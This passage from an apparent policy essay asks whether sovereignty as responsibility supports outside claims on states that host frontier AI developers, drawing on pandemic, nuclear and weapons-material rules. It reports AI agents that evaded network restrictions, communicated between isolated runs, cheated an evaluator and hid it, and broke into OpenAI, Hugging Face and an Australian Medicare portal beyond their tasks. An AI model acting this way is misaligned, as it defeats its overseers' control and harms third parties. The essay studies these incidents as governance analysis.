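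The amendments took effect in September 2025 for most countries, but eleven rejected them, seven because they first needed parliamentary approval. The United States objected to their content. Its health department said the amended Regulations would let WHO "order global lockdowns" (HHS, 2025). This is wrong, because the amendments left WHO's recommendations non-binding. The Standard's *Trump pulls US from World Health pandemic reforms* reports a broader complaint from the secretaries of health and state, that the changes risked interfering with the "national sovereign right to make health policy", and Tedros's reply that WHO cannot mandate lockdowns. States can therefore reject a rule as a threat to their sovereignty even when it gives outsiders no power to command them.

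### The Pandemic Agreement

WHO's members adopted a separate treaty, the Pandemic Agreement, on 20 May 2025. A committee had approved it the day before by 124 votes to none, with 11 abstentions, according to The Tribune's *World Health Organisation adopts first global Pandemic Agreement*. The text (WHO, 2025) would require each member to plan for preventing and detecting outbreaks. The plans would have to cover laboratory safety and security, which is the closest the treaty comes to regulating dangerous research. But this duty depends on national law and available resources, and the treaty sets no laboratory standard of its own.

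The negotiators took unusual care to protect sovereignty. Article 22 denies WHO any authority to "direct, order, alter or otherwise prescribe" a member's laws or policies, and specifies that WHO cannot impose travel bans, vaccination mandates or lockdowns. A future mechanism to support implementation must be "non-adversarial" and "non-punitive", and can only make recommendations. Disputes go to arbitration only if both sides agree. After two years in the treaty, a member can leave by giving a year's notice.

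Article 12 addresses Indonesia's old complaint through a system in which countries share dangerous pathogens and their genetic sequences and receive benefits "on an equal footing". In a pandemic emergency, participating manufacturers would aim to give WHO rapid access to 20 per cent of the vaccines, treatments and tests they produce for the disease. They would donate at least 10 per cent of their production, and WHO could buy the remainder of the 20 per cent at affordable prices. All parts of the system have to start at the same time, so that countries do not give up their samples before the benefits exist.

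Governments left the details to an annex, which they have been unable to agree on. Nobody can sign the treaty until WHO's assembly adopts the annex, and the treaty then needs sixty ratifications to take effect. In May 2026 the assembly extended the talks for up to another year. Developing countries insisted that companies sign binding contracts when they gain access (Rodrigues and Ramakrishnan, 2026, *WHA79*). When the talks resumed on 2 November, Algeria, speaking for African countries and some of their neighbours, said that a system of "access by design and benefit by convenience" would not earn trust (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). Indonesia, speaking for another group of states, said that no country wanted its response to the next pandemic to depend on charity. African countries want pathogens and data always to stay in national or regional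 hands. They would require a manufacturer seeking access to accept an agreement with the country or region and sign a benefit-sharing contract with WHO.

The negotiators now aim to finish the annex by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). The treaty has wide support. *With Only Three 'No' Votes, UN Adopts Political Declaration On Pandemic Preparedness* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that the UN General Assembly passed a declaration on pandemic preparedness in October 2026 by 153 votes to 3, with the United States, Israel and Argentina against. But a civil society alliance found few measurable commitments in the declaration, and the treaty still does not bind any state almost seven years after the outbreak in Wuhan.

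### Resolution 1540

The Security Council wrote the third set of rules, on materials for weapons of mass destruction, without a treaty. In February 2004 Abdul Qadeer Khan, a leading figure in Pakistan's nuclear programme, confessed on television to passing nuclear technology abroad. His network had supplied Libya, Iran and North Korea through private traders and workshops in several countries, including a Malaysian factory that made parts for uranium centrifuges. Existing treaties mainly governed the actions of states, and many countries had no adequate law against private trade of this kind. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, governments also feared that terrorists might buy from such networks.

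On 28 April 2004 the UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1540 under Chapter VII of the Charter, which made it binding on every UN member at once. States may not help private groups obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and they must pass and enforce laws that forbid anyone to make, acquire, possess or traffic in them. They must also track and guard related materials and control borders and exports. Unlike the duty to prevent, the resolution applies to states regardless of their form of government.

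A committee of Council members reviews what states have done. Each state had to file a first report within six months, and many were late, though nearly all have since reported at least once. The committee matches states that need help with states that offer it, and it visits a state only when invited. The resolution requires "appropriate" and "effective" controls without defining either word, so each government largely chooses its own. A breach has no automatic consequence. Some governments feared that the resolution might serve as a pretext for sanctions or force, which Chapter VII also covers. Britain, one of the resolution's sponsors, assured them that enforcement would need a new decision by the Council.

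Many governments accepted the aim but objected to the method. The Council had traditionally used Chapter VII to respond to particular crises, but this resolution, like the one on terrorist financing in 2001, set general rules with no end date. India warned that this upset the balance between the Council and the General Assembly. Pakistan, then a Council member, voted for the resolution but argued that fifteen states could not legislate for the world, and that five nuclear powers with vetoes were poorly placed to oversee non-proliferation.

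The sponsors replied that the gap was urgent, that a treaty would take years, and that the countries of most concern might never join one. The record of the Pandemic Agreement makes this argument look stronger now than it did in 2004. But the objection about who makes the rules also has force, because the permanent members could block any rule they didn't want applied to themselves, and the resolution did not touch their arsenals. The resolution probably succeeded because it required states to control smugglers and terrorists, whom hardly any government wanted to defend.

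### What states accept and what they refuse

The table compares the rules now in force, so it leaves out the Pandemic Agreement.

| Demand on the state | Reactors | Pathogens | Weapons materials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn others of an incident | Yes, if harm may cross a border | Yes, within 24 hours of assessment | Not under Resolution 1540 |
| Regulate private operators | Yes | Only indirectly, through core capacities | Yes |
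| Report on its own measures | Yes, to other members | Yes, to WHO's assembly | Yes, to a Council committee |
| Admit outside inspectors | Only if it agrees | Only if it agrees | Only if it agrees |
| Obey an outside order to stop | No | No | No, unless the Council makes a new decision |

States seem to accept duties that leave their own officials in charge. A government that regulates a power company or reports to a committee still decides what happens on its territory, and it often wants good regulation anyway. States seem more reluctant to accept uninvited inspections, which might expose something embarrassing or secret, or outside orders to stop an activity, which would put someone else in charge.

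Sovereignty as control can explain most of these duties, since states agreed to them by treaty or, for the Health Regulations, by not opting out. Even Resolution 1540 is binding because states promised in the UN Charter to carry out the Security Council's decisions. The cases are therefore better evidence of what governments will accept than of what they owe to outsiders regardless of consent. Similar duties for AI, such as reporting incidents, would have precedents, but mostly in rules that governments had accepted.

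States have accepted compulsory inspection in some related fields. Under the NPT, countries without nuclear weapons must let IAEA inspectors verify that they are not diverting nuclear material to bombs. An inspector may therefore be entitled to count the fuel at a reactor but not to check whether the reactor is safe. The five nuclear powers that the treaty recognises are exempt, apart from inspections they volunteer for. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 goes further, since inspectors also visit chemical plants in the United States, Russia and China. Any member can also demand a "challenge inspection" of another member, which has no right to refuse. No member has ever demanded one, and an American law lets the president turn inspectors away on grounds of national security.

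States probably accept inspections under weapons treaties because each wants proof that its rivals are keeping the same promise. An unsafe reactor endangers neighbouring states but gives its government no military advantage over them, so they have less reason to open their own plants in exchange for access to it. Even under weapons treaties, a determined government can block inspections. In 1993 the IAEA demanded access to two sites in North Korea, which refused and announced that it was leaving the NPT.

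Outsiders have also persuaded states to shut dangerous reactors by offering incentives. The European Union made Lithuania, Slovakia and Bulgaria promise to close old Soviet-designed reactors as a condition of membership, and helped pay for the closures. In 1995, Ukraine agreed with the leading industrial countries to close the reactors still operating at Chernobyl in return for financial help. The last one stopped in December 2000, more than fourteen years after the explosion.

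## Does the argument carry over to frontier AI development?

States agreed to most of the rules on reactors, pathogens and weapons materials, so outsiders can hold them to their word. No comparable agreement covers frontier AI. An outside claim therefore has to rest on something other than a promise, and sovereignty as responsibility is one candidate. The argument would run as follows:

1. Sovereignty carries duties to people outside a state's borders.
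2. One of these duties is not to expose outsiders to grave risk without due care.
3. Frontier AI built under a state's jurisdiction exposes outsiders to grave risk.
4. The state is unwilling or unable to control that risk.
5. Outsiders therefore have a claim on the state that it cannot dismiss as interference.

The argument in this section is a reconstruction. Nobody seems to have published a sustained case that applies sovereignty as responsibility to frontier AI by name, although Luban's list of threats to peace includes some automated systems. The nearest work starts from other questions. ICT4Peace's *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (2026) asks whether the rush to build national AI systems makes international coordination harder, and proposes a three-layer scheme for governing AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025)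 is a draft treaty that would permit action against states building AI far more capable than people, with airstrikes as a last resort. Its drafters expect world leaders to support this once they understand the danger, so they rely on agreement rather than on a theory of sovereignty. Most lawyers who write about the subject ask what existing international law requires.

### Duties to outsiders

Governments have never accepted the first premise in its general form. In 2005 they accepted duties only toward people on their own territory, and trustee sovereignty and R2H remain mostly theories. But the argument needs only the narrower duty in the second premise, which existing law partly establishes. Under the no-harm rule, a state must take due care that activities under its control do not seriously damage other states. In 1941 an international tribunal held Canada responsible for fumes from a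 smelter in British Columbia that had damaged land in Washington State, even though a private company owned it.

The rule also covers some unlikely disasters. The 2001 draft articles of the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, include activities with a low probability of causing disastrous harm across a border, but only if the harm comes through the activity's physical consequences. An engineered virus would have such consequences, though someone would have to make and release it. Draining a bank account probably would not. A government could therefore accept the rule for smelters and reactors and still deny that it covers most of what an AI system might do.

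The rule requires care, not success, so what it demands of states depends on what counts as care. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, describe a 1932 American case about a tugboat that had no working radio receiver. Most tugs did without one at the time, but the court still found a breach of the duty of care because a receiver cost little compared with the lost cargo. If the same reasoning applied to states, a government could not show due care merely by pointing out that its AI companies were as careful as their competitors.

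A state must also have been able to foresee the danger, and with AI that is now hard to deny. UN News (2026) reports that Secretary-General Guterres said, "We can no longer say we did not know," when a UN scientific panel published its first report in July 2026.

### How grave is the risk?

Frontier AI could endanger people abroad in two main ways. Someone could misuse it, or its developers could lose control of it.

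For misuse, the evidence on biological weapons is worrying but indirect. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a summary of a report by international experts, says that major developers added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop such weapons. That is much weaker than finding that the models would help, but the developers, who know their own systems best, thought the possibility serious enough to act on.

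Loss of control is harder to assess. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which has 40 members from all regions. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a brief the panel published in September 2026, covers what AI agents did in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests between May and July, without a human directing the individual steps. The agents got around network restrictions and communicated between runs that were supposed to be separate. They cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also broke into parts of OpenAI's own systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

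Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-chairs the panel, said researchers had long named three conditions for losing control of a system: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. In the panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), he said all three had now come together "in a real system, not a laboratory". But people did stop the agents, and the panel thought the immediate lesson was that basic cybersecurity had been neglected. The panel gave no probability for a severe loss of control, but refused to treat that uncertainty as a sign that AI would remain controllable. It also noted that failures can cross national borders.

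Experts still disagree widely about the most extreme outcomes. According to ASIS, a security industry association, the 2026 expert report found that some specialists consider loss of control implausible while others think it likely enough to need attention. The third premise doesn't depend on resolving this disagreement. A cyberattack that shut down hospitals in several countries would be grave without threatening human survival, and the events of 2026 make such harm quite plausible. The claim that frontier AI might kill everyone is much less certain, though it has the largest consequences if true.

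### A risk is different from a massacre

The framers of R2P were thinking mainly of atrocities. In Rwanda, witnesses could report the killings, and outsiders who wanted to help knew roughly what had to stop. A risk, by contrast, may never produce any victims. Its size is an estimate, and two careful people can reach very different figures from the same evidence. Even afterwards, it is hard to tell whether a precaution prevented a disaster or whether the disaster was never going to happen. Unlike a massacre, a risky activity may also benefit the people it endangers, as AI does when it helps with medical research.

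People can have a complaint about a risk even if it never causes harm. If someone loads one chamber of a revolver at random and fires it at a stranger, the stranger has been wronged even if the gun only clicks. The complaint depends on whether the person taking the risk had a good enough reason and took enough care, and a government can be asked to explain both.

The answer depends heavily on the test used, as an invented example shows. Suppose a planned training run has a 1-in-10,000 chance of producing a system that kills everyone alive, about 8.2 billion people. Multiplying the two gives 820,000 expected deaths, roughly the number killed in the Rwandan genocide by a common estimate.

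The 2001 commission required large-scale loss of life, "actual or apprehended", before outsiders could use force. If that means expected loss, the training run easily meets this requirement. But the commission defended acting in advance only on "clear evidence of likely large scale killing", and the run in the example has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing anyone. It would fail this test even if a government knew that chance for certain, because the killing would still be unlikely.

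The second reading fits the commission's text better, since the commission also required the harm to be "imminently likely". That reading is also a safer rule for war. Under the expected-loss reading, even a chance of 1 in 10 million gives 820 expected deaths, and a government looking for a pretext could raise the total as far as it liked by adjusting an estimate nobody can check. An honest calculation would also have to subtract the deaths AI might prevent and count those a war would cause.

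But the commission's test for war is the wrong test for milder measures. Nuclear regulators commonly use a chance of about 1 in 10,000 a year as the limit for severe core damage at an existing reactor, even though a meltdown would kill only a tiny fraction of the number of people in the example. They ask to see the operator's safety case even when a meltdown is unlikely. Evans's rule that weaker evidence calls for wider multilateral support also supports this distinction, since he meant it for coercion, not for requests for information.

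### Unwilling or unable?

The commission used "unwilling or unable" for states that fail to protect people from mass killing. International lawyers also use the phrase in a contested claim that a country may defend itself by force against an armed group in another state that won't or can't stop it. This second use does not fit AI developers, because they are not attacking anyone. The fourth premise concerns whether a government controls a risk that private companies create in the ordinary course of business.

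The United States and China can control the companies that develop frontier AI because the work requires large data centres and scarce chips, which officials can find. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) concludes that countries with little AI capability cannot realistically keep pace with the frontier, so the power to control its development will probably stay in few hands. It also recounts how users outside the United States lost access to the most capable models in June 2026, which it treats as an early test of how producer states use their control. The episode shows that a frontier model can be kept from much of the world, although restricting who may use a model is not the same as making it safe.

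Neither government can guarantee that a frontier system will behave. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* chiefly warned that safeguards cannot keep pace with capabilities, and Rudaw quotes it as finding "no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions". A government can forbid a training run, or allow it with imperfect safeguards, but it cannot simply order the company to build a safe version. It also cannot recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. So for the most capable systems still in development, the main issue is whether governments are willing to use the power they have.

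American law had done little to compel caution by late 2026. In 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's governor vetoed a bill on catastrophic risks from AI in 2024. A narrower California law of 2025 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but it does not require a licence to train a model. In October 2026 Congress was considering a broader AI bill, and Anthropic was circulating a weaker one. Under Anthropic's version, the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). A danger that builds over several model generations might not meet that standard until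 very late.

China regulates AI more heavily, but largely for other purposes. Under rules in force since 2023, companies must assess and register public AI services that could influence opinion. The rules exempt systems that a developer does not offer to the public in China, so they would not necessarily cover a dangerous model inside a laboratory. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies in October 2026, partly to prevent misuse, but would exempt technology already released as open source. The exemption is understandable because export controls can do little about files that anyone can already copy, but it leaves out the models that are hardest to control.

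Most of the remaining safeguards depend on the companies. CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities* notes that many companies have published voluntary safety frameworks, but only a few jurisdictions have begun to write risk management into law. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic went further than publishing a framework. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (work to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend). Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

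Anthropic gave up something of commercial value, so the delay is evidence that a leading company takes the risk seriously and can slow down when it chooses. But it is very weak evidence that the United States controls the risk, because no law required the delay, Anthropic can end it at any time, and competitors could keep training. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

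Self-restraint has worked better in biology. Chesterman (2021), in *Weapons of Mass Disruption*, describes how biologists met at Asilomar in 1975, after a moratorium on gene-splicing, and agreed on safety guidelines that many countries soon turned into laws or conditions of funding. Nearly all of the biologists worked at public institutions, and most of the leading researchers could fit in a single meeting. AI companies, by contrast, compete with one another and have investors to satisfy. Chesterman concludes that industry standards can manage many of the risks, but that states are essential for enforcing a ban on weaponised or uncontainable AI. Asilomar also supports this conclusion, because governments made the biologists' guidelines binding.

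Governments may hold back because each fears that if it slows its own companies, a rival will take the lead, a concern the 2001 commission did not have to consider. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) quotes the argument that an American moratorium on superintelligence would "hand an enormous advantage to China", then presents a game-theoretic model in which, under certain conditions, a moratorium serves a state's own interest. Whether those conditions hold is uncertain. Even so, a government that refuses to act alone might be willing to act with others, and calling it simply "unwilling" would hide this.

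The fourth premise is much easier to defend if it claims only that neither government has shown outsiders that it is taking due care. To say that either is "manifestly failing", the phrase from the 2005 agreement, would be an exaggeration, because both have some rules and could quickly write more. Outsiders lack reassurance partly because they can see so little. Kierans and colleagues describe the safety practices of frontier developers as "often highly opaque" and say that checking them is mostly left to the companies or to evaluators they hire. A government may therefore not know enough about its own companies to reassure anyone else.

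### What kind of claim follows?

The argument has a small gap between its second and fourth premises. A state can take every reasonable precaution, and so meet its duty of care, but still be unable to control a risk. The commission's residual responsibility covers this case because it can pass to other states even if the first state is not at fault. For frontier AI there is a second way to close the gap, because a government can refuse permission for a training run, whereas it cannot stop the rain that causes a flood. If nobody can control the risk from an optional activity well enough, due care may require a government not to allow the activity yet.

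The weaker version of the fourth premise supports only a weaker conclusion. On the conditional view of sovereignty, outsiders would first have to show a breach, which is difficult because the companies are opaque. The argument is therefore strongest on the responsibility view, and when outsiders claim only a right to be told what precautions exist. It does not establish that they may decide whether those precautions are good enough, let alone stop the work.

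### A government's failure toward its own people

A second argument does not depend on the disputed duties to outsiders. A catastrophe large enough to threaten the world would also kill Americans and Chinese. A government that tolerates such a risk may be failing its own people, which is the failure Deng originally had in mind.

In *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, Alexander and Simon (2026) briefly set out the legal basis while discussing whether advanced AI systems could have rights of their own. They point out that the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects life and the security of the person. Under human rights law, a state can be responsible for failing to protect people from killers who are not its agents, and Alexander and Simon think such killers would probably include AI systems. Their appeal to the ban on genocide is less convincing, because genocide requires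 intent to destroy a particular group, and a company that loses control of its system has no such intent.

This route has the advantage of starting from duties that nearly every government accepts. It also makes the complaint harder to describe as a conflict between national interests. But it covers only risks to the developer state's own population. If an AI system made it easier to attack badly defended computers in poor countries, a rich developer state might still protect its own people well.

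Consent is a further difficulty. Deng was writing about displaced people whose governments treated them as enemies. Americans can vote for politicians who promise to regulate AI, and if they choose the benefits along with the risks, it is not obvious that foreigners should complain on their behalf. Chinese citizens have no such vote, but they have not asked foreign governments to speak for them. People cannot consent to a risk they do not know about, so the second route is most convincing where a government hides the danger from them.

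### A duty to regulate AI

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) makes the most developed legal argument in this area, that states already have an obligation under international law to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. The argument does not use the idea of responsible sovereignty. The paper does not claim that extinction is likely, but it notes that existing measures, including the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, do not specifically address the possibility.

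Druzin and colleagues begin with the precautionary principle. Its best-known version is in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a 1992 environmental conference. Under that version, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. The principle has since spread from pollution to chemicals, biotechnology and food safety. Druzin and colleagues conclude that it is now a general principle of law that applies to AI. They add that its purpose was always partly to protect human life.

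Druzin and colleagues consider whether the principle requires states to act or only permits them to. On the weaker view, the principle protects a government that chooses to regulate, for example against a complaint that its rules restrict trade. On the stronger view, a government breaches its duty of care if it ignores a plausible danger. They support the stronger view with a 2011 opinion on seabed mining from a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea. The chamber held that the duty of care applies even where the evidence is insufficient, so long as there are "plausible indications of potential risks".

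The second half of the argument rests on the right to life. The rule against arbitrary killing binds only states, not companies. But a state must also protect people from threats that others create, and the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the covenant, says this duty covers "reasonably foreseeable threats". A state can breach it even if nobody dies. To extend the duty across borders, Druzin and colleagues cite a 2017 opinion in which the Inter-American Court of Human Rights said that a state can be responsible for significant damage to people abroad from activities on its territory. They conclude that a state must keep assessing the risks of AI and create a legal framework for licensing, operating and supervising AI development, but they leave the form of that regulation open.

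Each step has opponents, as Druzin and colleagues partly acknowledge. They cite a World Trade Organization panel, which found in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a general principle, and the scholar Arie Trouwborst, who thinks it applies only to the environment. They also suggest it would be logical to make developers prove their systems safe before selling them, but admit that this reversal of the burden of proof lacks sufficient international support. In a 2010 case about pulp mills, the International Court of Justice declined to interpret precaution as reversing the burden of proof.

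The human rights half of the argument is weaker than they make it seem. In one of their examples, from 2022, Torres Strait Islanders complained that Australia had not protected them from climate change, and the Human Rights Committee considered dangers ten to fifteen years away. But the majority found no violation of the right to life, partly because Australia still had time to act. Governments could say the same about AI for years. The European Court of Human Rights has required a "real and immediate risk" in cases about threats to particular people, and in 2024 it refused to let young people in Portugal sue other European states over their emissions. So the two regional courts disagree about whether states owe human rights duties to people abroad, who matter most to the argument over frontier AI.

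Complaints against the United States or China would also be hard to bring. Druzin and colleagues favour human rights law partly because it has courts and committees that can hear complaints, but neither country is subject to the European or Inter-American courts, and neither has accepted individual complaints to the Human Rights Committee. China has not ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, and the United States has long denied that the covenant binds it outside its own territory. Druzin and colleagues can answer that the right to life is also customary law, which binds every state, but a duty to protect foreigners from an uncertain risk from AI is hardly established in customary law.

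Other critics object to the policy. Druzin and colleagues discuss John McGinnis, who argues that regulating AI for existential risk would sacrifice large and certain benefits to avoid a speculative danger, and that regulators should wait until they know more. This is a fair criticism of a duty to stop whenever harm is conceivable, because a rule that strict would also forbid delaying a technology that might cure fatal diseases. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made much the same complaint about precaution in general, but he accepted a large margin of safety for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. The UN panel, however, warned that governments that wait for clear evidence may get it only when it is too late to act.

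Together, the legal authorities that Druzin and colleagues collect make a good case that a state should at least assess the risk and supervise its developers. They do not establish that the law already forbids a state to let frontier development continue. Druzin and colleagues also make some factual claims that need care, such as their claim that the spread of dangerous AI may be hard to contain because the barriers to building it are low. That may be true of older capabilities as they become cheaper, but *Sovereign by necessity?* gives good reason to doubt it at the frontier, where a duty on a few states could still accomplish a good deal.

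### Is the doctrine redundant?

If the no-harm rule and human rights law already require states to control dangerous AI, sovereignty as responsibility may seem to add only a new name for the same duty. This is a strong objection, because a lawyer who can cite a rule that binds the United States does not need a theory of what sovereignty means.

Defenders might answer that the doctrine makes a state explain itself before harm occurs. Existing law can do this too. In 2001 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea heard a dispute between Ireland and the United Kingdom over a British nuclear fuel plant on the Irish Sea coast. It held that "prudence and caution" required the two countries to exchange information about the risks and work out how to deal with them, and Ireland did not have to show that the plant had harmed anyone.

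Existing law has gaps. It is uncertain whether the no-harm rule covers damage done through computers, or whether a state's human rights duties protect foreigners from its companies. Sovereignty as responsibility offers a reason to close these gaps in favour of foreigners. But it cannot close them by itself if judges treat it as the International Court of Justice treated fairness between generations in 2025, as a guide to interpreting rules and not as a source of duties. It would then be useful mainly in political arguments for a treaty or for a broader reading of a rule.

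Compensation law also deals poorly with the largest risks. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, looks to nuclear liability, environmental law and vaccine injury schemes for ways to compensate people whom AI harms across borders, such as strict liability and pooled funds. These could help after a serious cyberattack, though Tran doubts that rival powers will cooperate easily. They would be useless after a catastrophe that left nobody to pay or be paid, so only prevention can address the worst cases. But the no-harm rule is already a duty of prevention, so the need for prevention is a stronger argument for enforcing that rule earlier than for adding a second doctrine.

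The doctrine does add residual responsibility. The no-harm rule gives a threatened state grounds for complaint but mostly leaves other countries free to do nothing. Under the 2001 report, if a state cannot or will not control a danger that directly threatens people abroad, other states acquire a responsibility of their own. For AI, that could mean helping a government that lacks the expertise to supervise its developers, or supporting a small country whose complaint a great power is ignoring. This part of the doctrine has the least legal support because it rests on one undeveloped clause that governments left out in 2005.

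Diplomats can also use sovereignty as responsibility to answer a government that calls its AI industry a purely domestic matter. The no-harm rule can answer that claim too, but only by treating the duty to prevent harm to other countries as a limit on sovereignty, whereas sovereignty as responsibility makes the duty part of the authority the government is claiming. It is doubtful that this would persuade anyone, and the doctrine's association with armed intervention may make some governments less receptive. A diplomat who wants safety records from Washington or Beijing would probably do better to begin with the no-harm rule.

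## What could outsiders demand of a state that hosts frontier AI developers?

Outside claims on a developer state range from a request for safety records to an airstrike on a data centre, and evidence that justifies one claim may fall far short of justifying the next. The table orders nine claims roughly by how much control the state would lose. Compensation fits this order badly because it can cost a state a great deal of money without restricting its decisions.

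| Claim | Best support | What outsiders must show first | For AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons for a decision | Trustee sovereignty | It may affect them | No general duty toward foreigners |
| Notice of incidents | Responsible sovereignty, sovereign obligation | The incident could affect people abroad | A US–China channel |
| Consultation | Trustee sovereignty | A planned activity may affect them | General talks |
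| Inspection | R2H, but in practice an agreement | Doubts about the state's own account, or a mutual promise | Voluntary testing |
| Compensation | The no-harm rule, more than the doctrine | Damage, its cause and a lack of due care | Lawsuits against companies |
| Agreed limits | Responsible sovereignty, R2H | Both sides would gain | Draft treaties |
| An order to stop | Residual responsibility | Grave danger that the state cannot or will not control | None from outside |
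| Sanctions | The 2001 report, sovereign obligation | A breach, unless the measure is merely a refusal to trade | Export controls with other aims |
| Force | The 2001 report | All six of the commission's conditions | None |

### Reasons and consultation

The US government seems to control its developers more than its published law suggests. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the National Security Agency (NSA) examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and sometimes slows them. The administration has rejected or pulled back several. VandeHei likens this to "a secret regulatory regime" and says it isn't clear why the administration keeps it quiet.

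If this is accurate, it weakens the charge that the US government is unwilling to control the risk. But foreigners still can't tell what the NSA looks for, or whether it considers harm abroad. An agency responsible for American security might approve a model that endangers badly defended hospitals in Kenya. Under trustee sovereignty, the United States would have to explain in general terms what it checks and how it weighs harm to foreigners. It could keep the tests secret, since publishing them might help attackers. China would have to give a similar explanation for the open-weight models its developers release.

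Consultation is a stronger demand, because outsiders would be heard while they could still change the decision. Some nuclear rules give this right to countries near a planned reactor. A frontier model could affect distant countries as much as nearby ones, and no government could consult 190 others before every training run. It could instead consult them about general rules, such as which tests a model must pass before release.

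Outsiders might begin making demands at the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which is open to every member state and is due to meet in Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. The General Assembly created it along with a scientific panel on AI. Both bodies deal only with non-military AI, and the panel's reports may not prescribe policy. In the Dialogue, a Kenyan delegate can ask an American delegate about safeguards, but has no right to an answer.

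### The Medicare breach

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health agency. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of public models. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient-level records or personal information.

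OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past runs. OpenAI told Australia on 10 September, by emailing an inbox for tip-offs from the public. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that this had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI said it had wanted to finish investigating before giving a detailed account. It accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

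For nearly eight of the twelve weeks, OpenAI apparently did not know what its agent had done. A duty to notify could not have helped then, though a duty to monitor agents while they are running might have. For the last four weeks, the company knew and said nothing. A rule like the one for disease outbreaks, which allows 24 hours after officials have assessed an event, would have required a warning in mid-August. Australian officials were also slow, taking a day and a half to notice the email, and the prime minister's office heard about the breach only after nine days.

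Under sovereignty as control, Australia had no grounds for complaint against the United States unless the United States had promised to prevent or report such incidents. Australia could still apply its own law to OpenAI, because the agent broke into Australian computers. The responsibility to protect (R2P), as governments accepted it in 2005, gives Australia no further claim, because the breach was not an atrocity.

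Haass's concept of sovereign obligation fits the case best. His proposed code for cyberspace covers attacks by private groups, but nobody at OpenAI ordered this attack, so the code would also have to cover agents that break into systems without instructions. The United States would then have an obligation to Australia to make companies secure their agents. Responsible sovereignty would add a duty to answer for the incident and negotiate a rule for future ones.

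As a trustee, the United States would have had to consider Australians when it decided what companies may let their agents do on the internet, and to pass on any warning it had. If it knew nothing, its fault was that it had no rule requiring OpenAI to report the breach. Such a rule would impose very little burden, so it is hard to think of a reason for not having one that Australians should accept. California's 2025 law requires developers to report certain serious incidents to a state office, but not to foreign governments. R2H would go further and require governments to build a shared reporting system that includes the companies, although a break-in at a statistics portal is far less serious than a threat to peace.

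All these versions place the duty on the United States. Any legal duty that OpenAI itself owed to Australia would have to come from ordinary law, and Australia may soon pass more of it. Information Age reports that the breach has strengthened the Australian government's case for AI safety legislation in 2027. For a country whose market matters to the companies, legislating is probably a faster route than persuading the US government. Poorer countries have less market leverage.

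Compensation would be harder to get from the United States than notice. Australia might sue OpenAI for the cost of investigating and repairing the portal. But it would have to show serious damage and a lack of due care to claim against the United States under the no-harm rule, and the known damage was slight. One reason to set a lower threshold for notice than for compensation is that other governments can learn from a near miss how an agent gets into a system. They would lose that chance if companies reported only serious damage.

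### The cryptography disclosure

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They did not disclose which algorithms were affected, how they found the weaknesses, or exactly when. They said the weaknesses do not affect the newer US standards designed to withstand quantum computers and are not an immediate threat to the public.

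VandeHei traces the private talks to the summer. The first official warning came on 2 December, when US agencies disclosed that AI companies had made the discoveries. The NSA urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to newer encryption (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). A day later, Britain's cybersecurity agency said it had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). Other allies seem to have heard less. EU countries worried that the United States was not giving them full information about the risk, according to an Azerbaijani site's summary of a Politico report (Зеркало.az, 2026, *Европа опасается новых угроз кибербезопасности из-за недостатка информации из США*).

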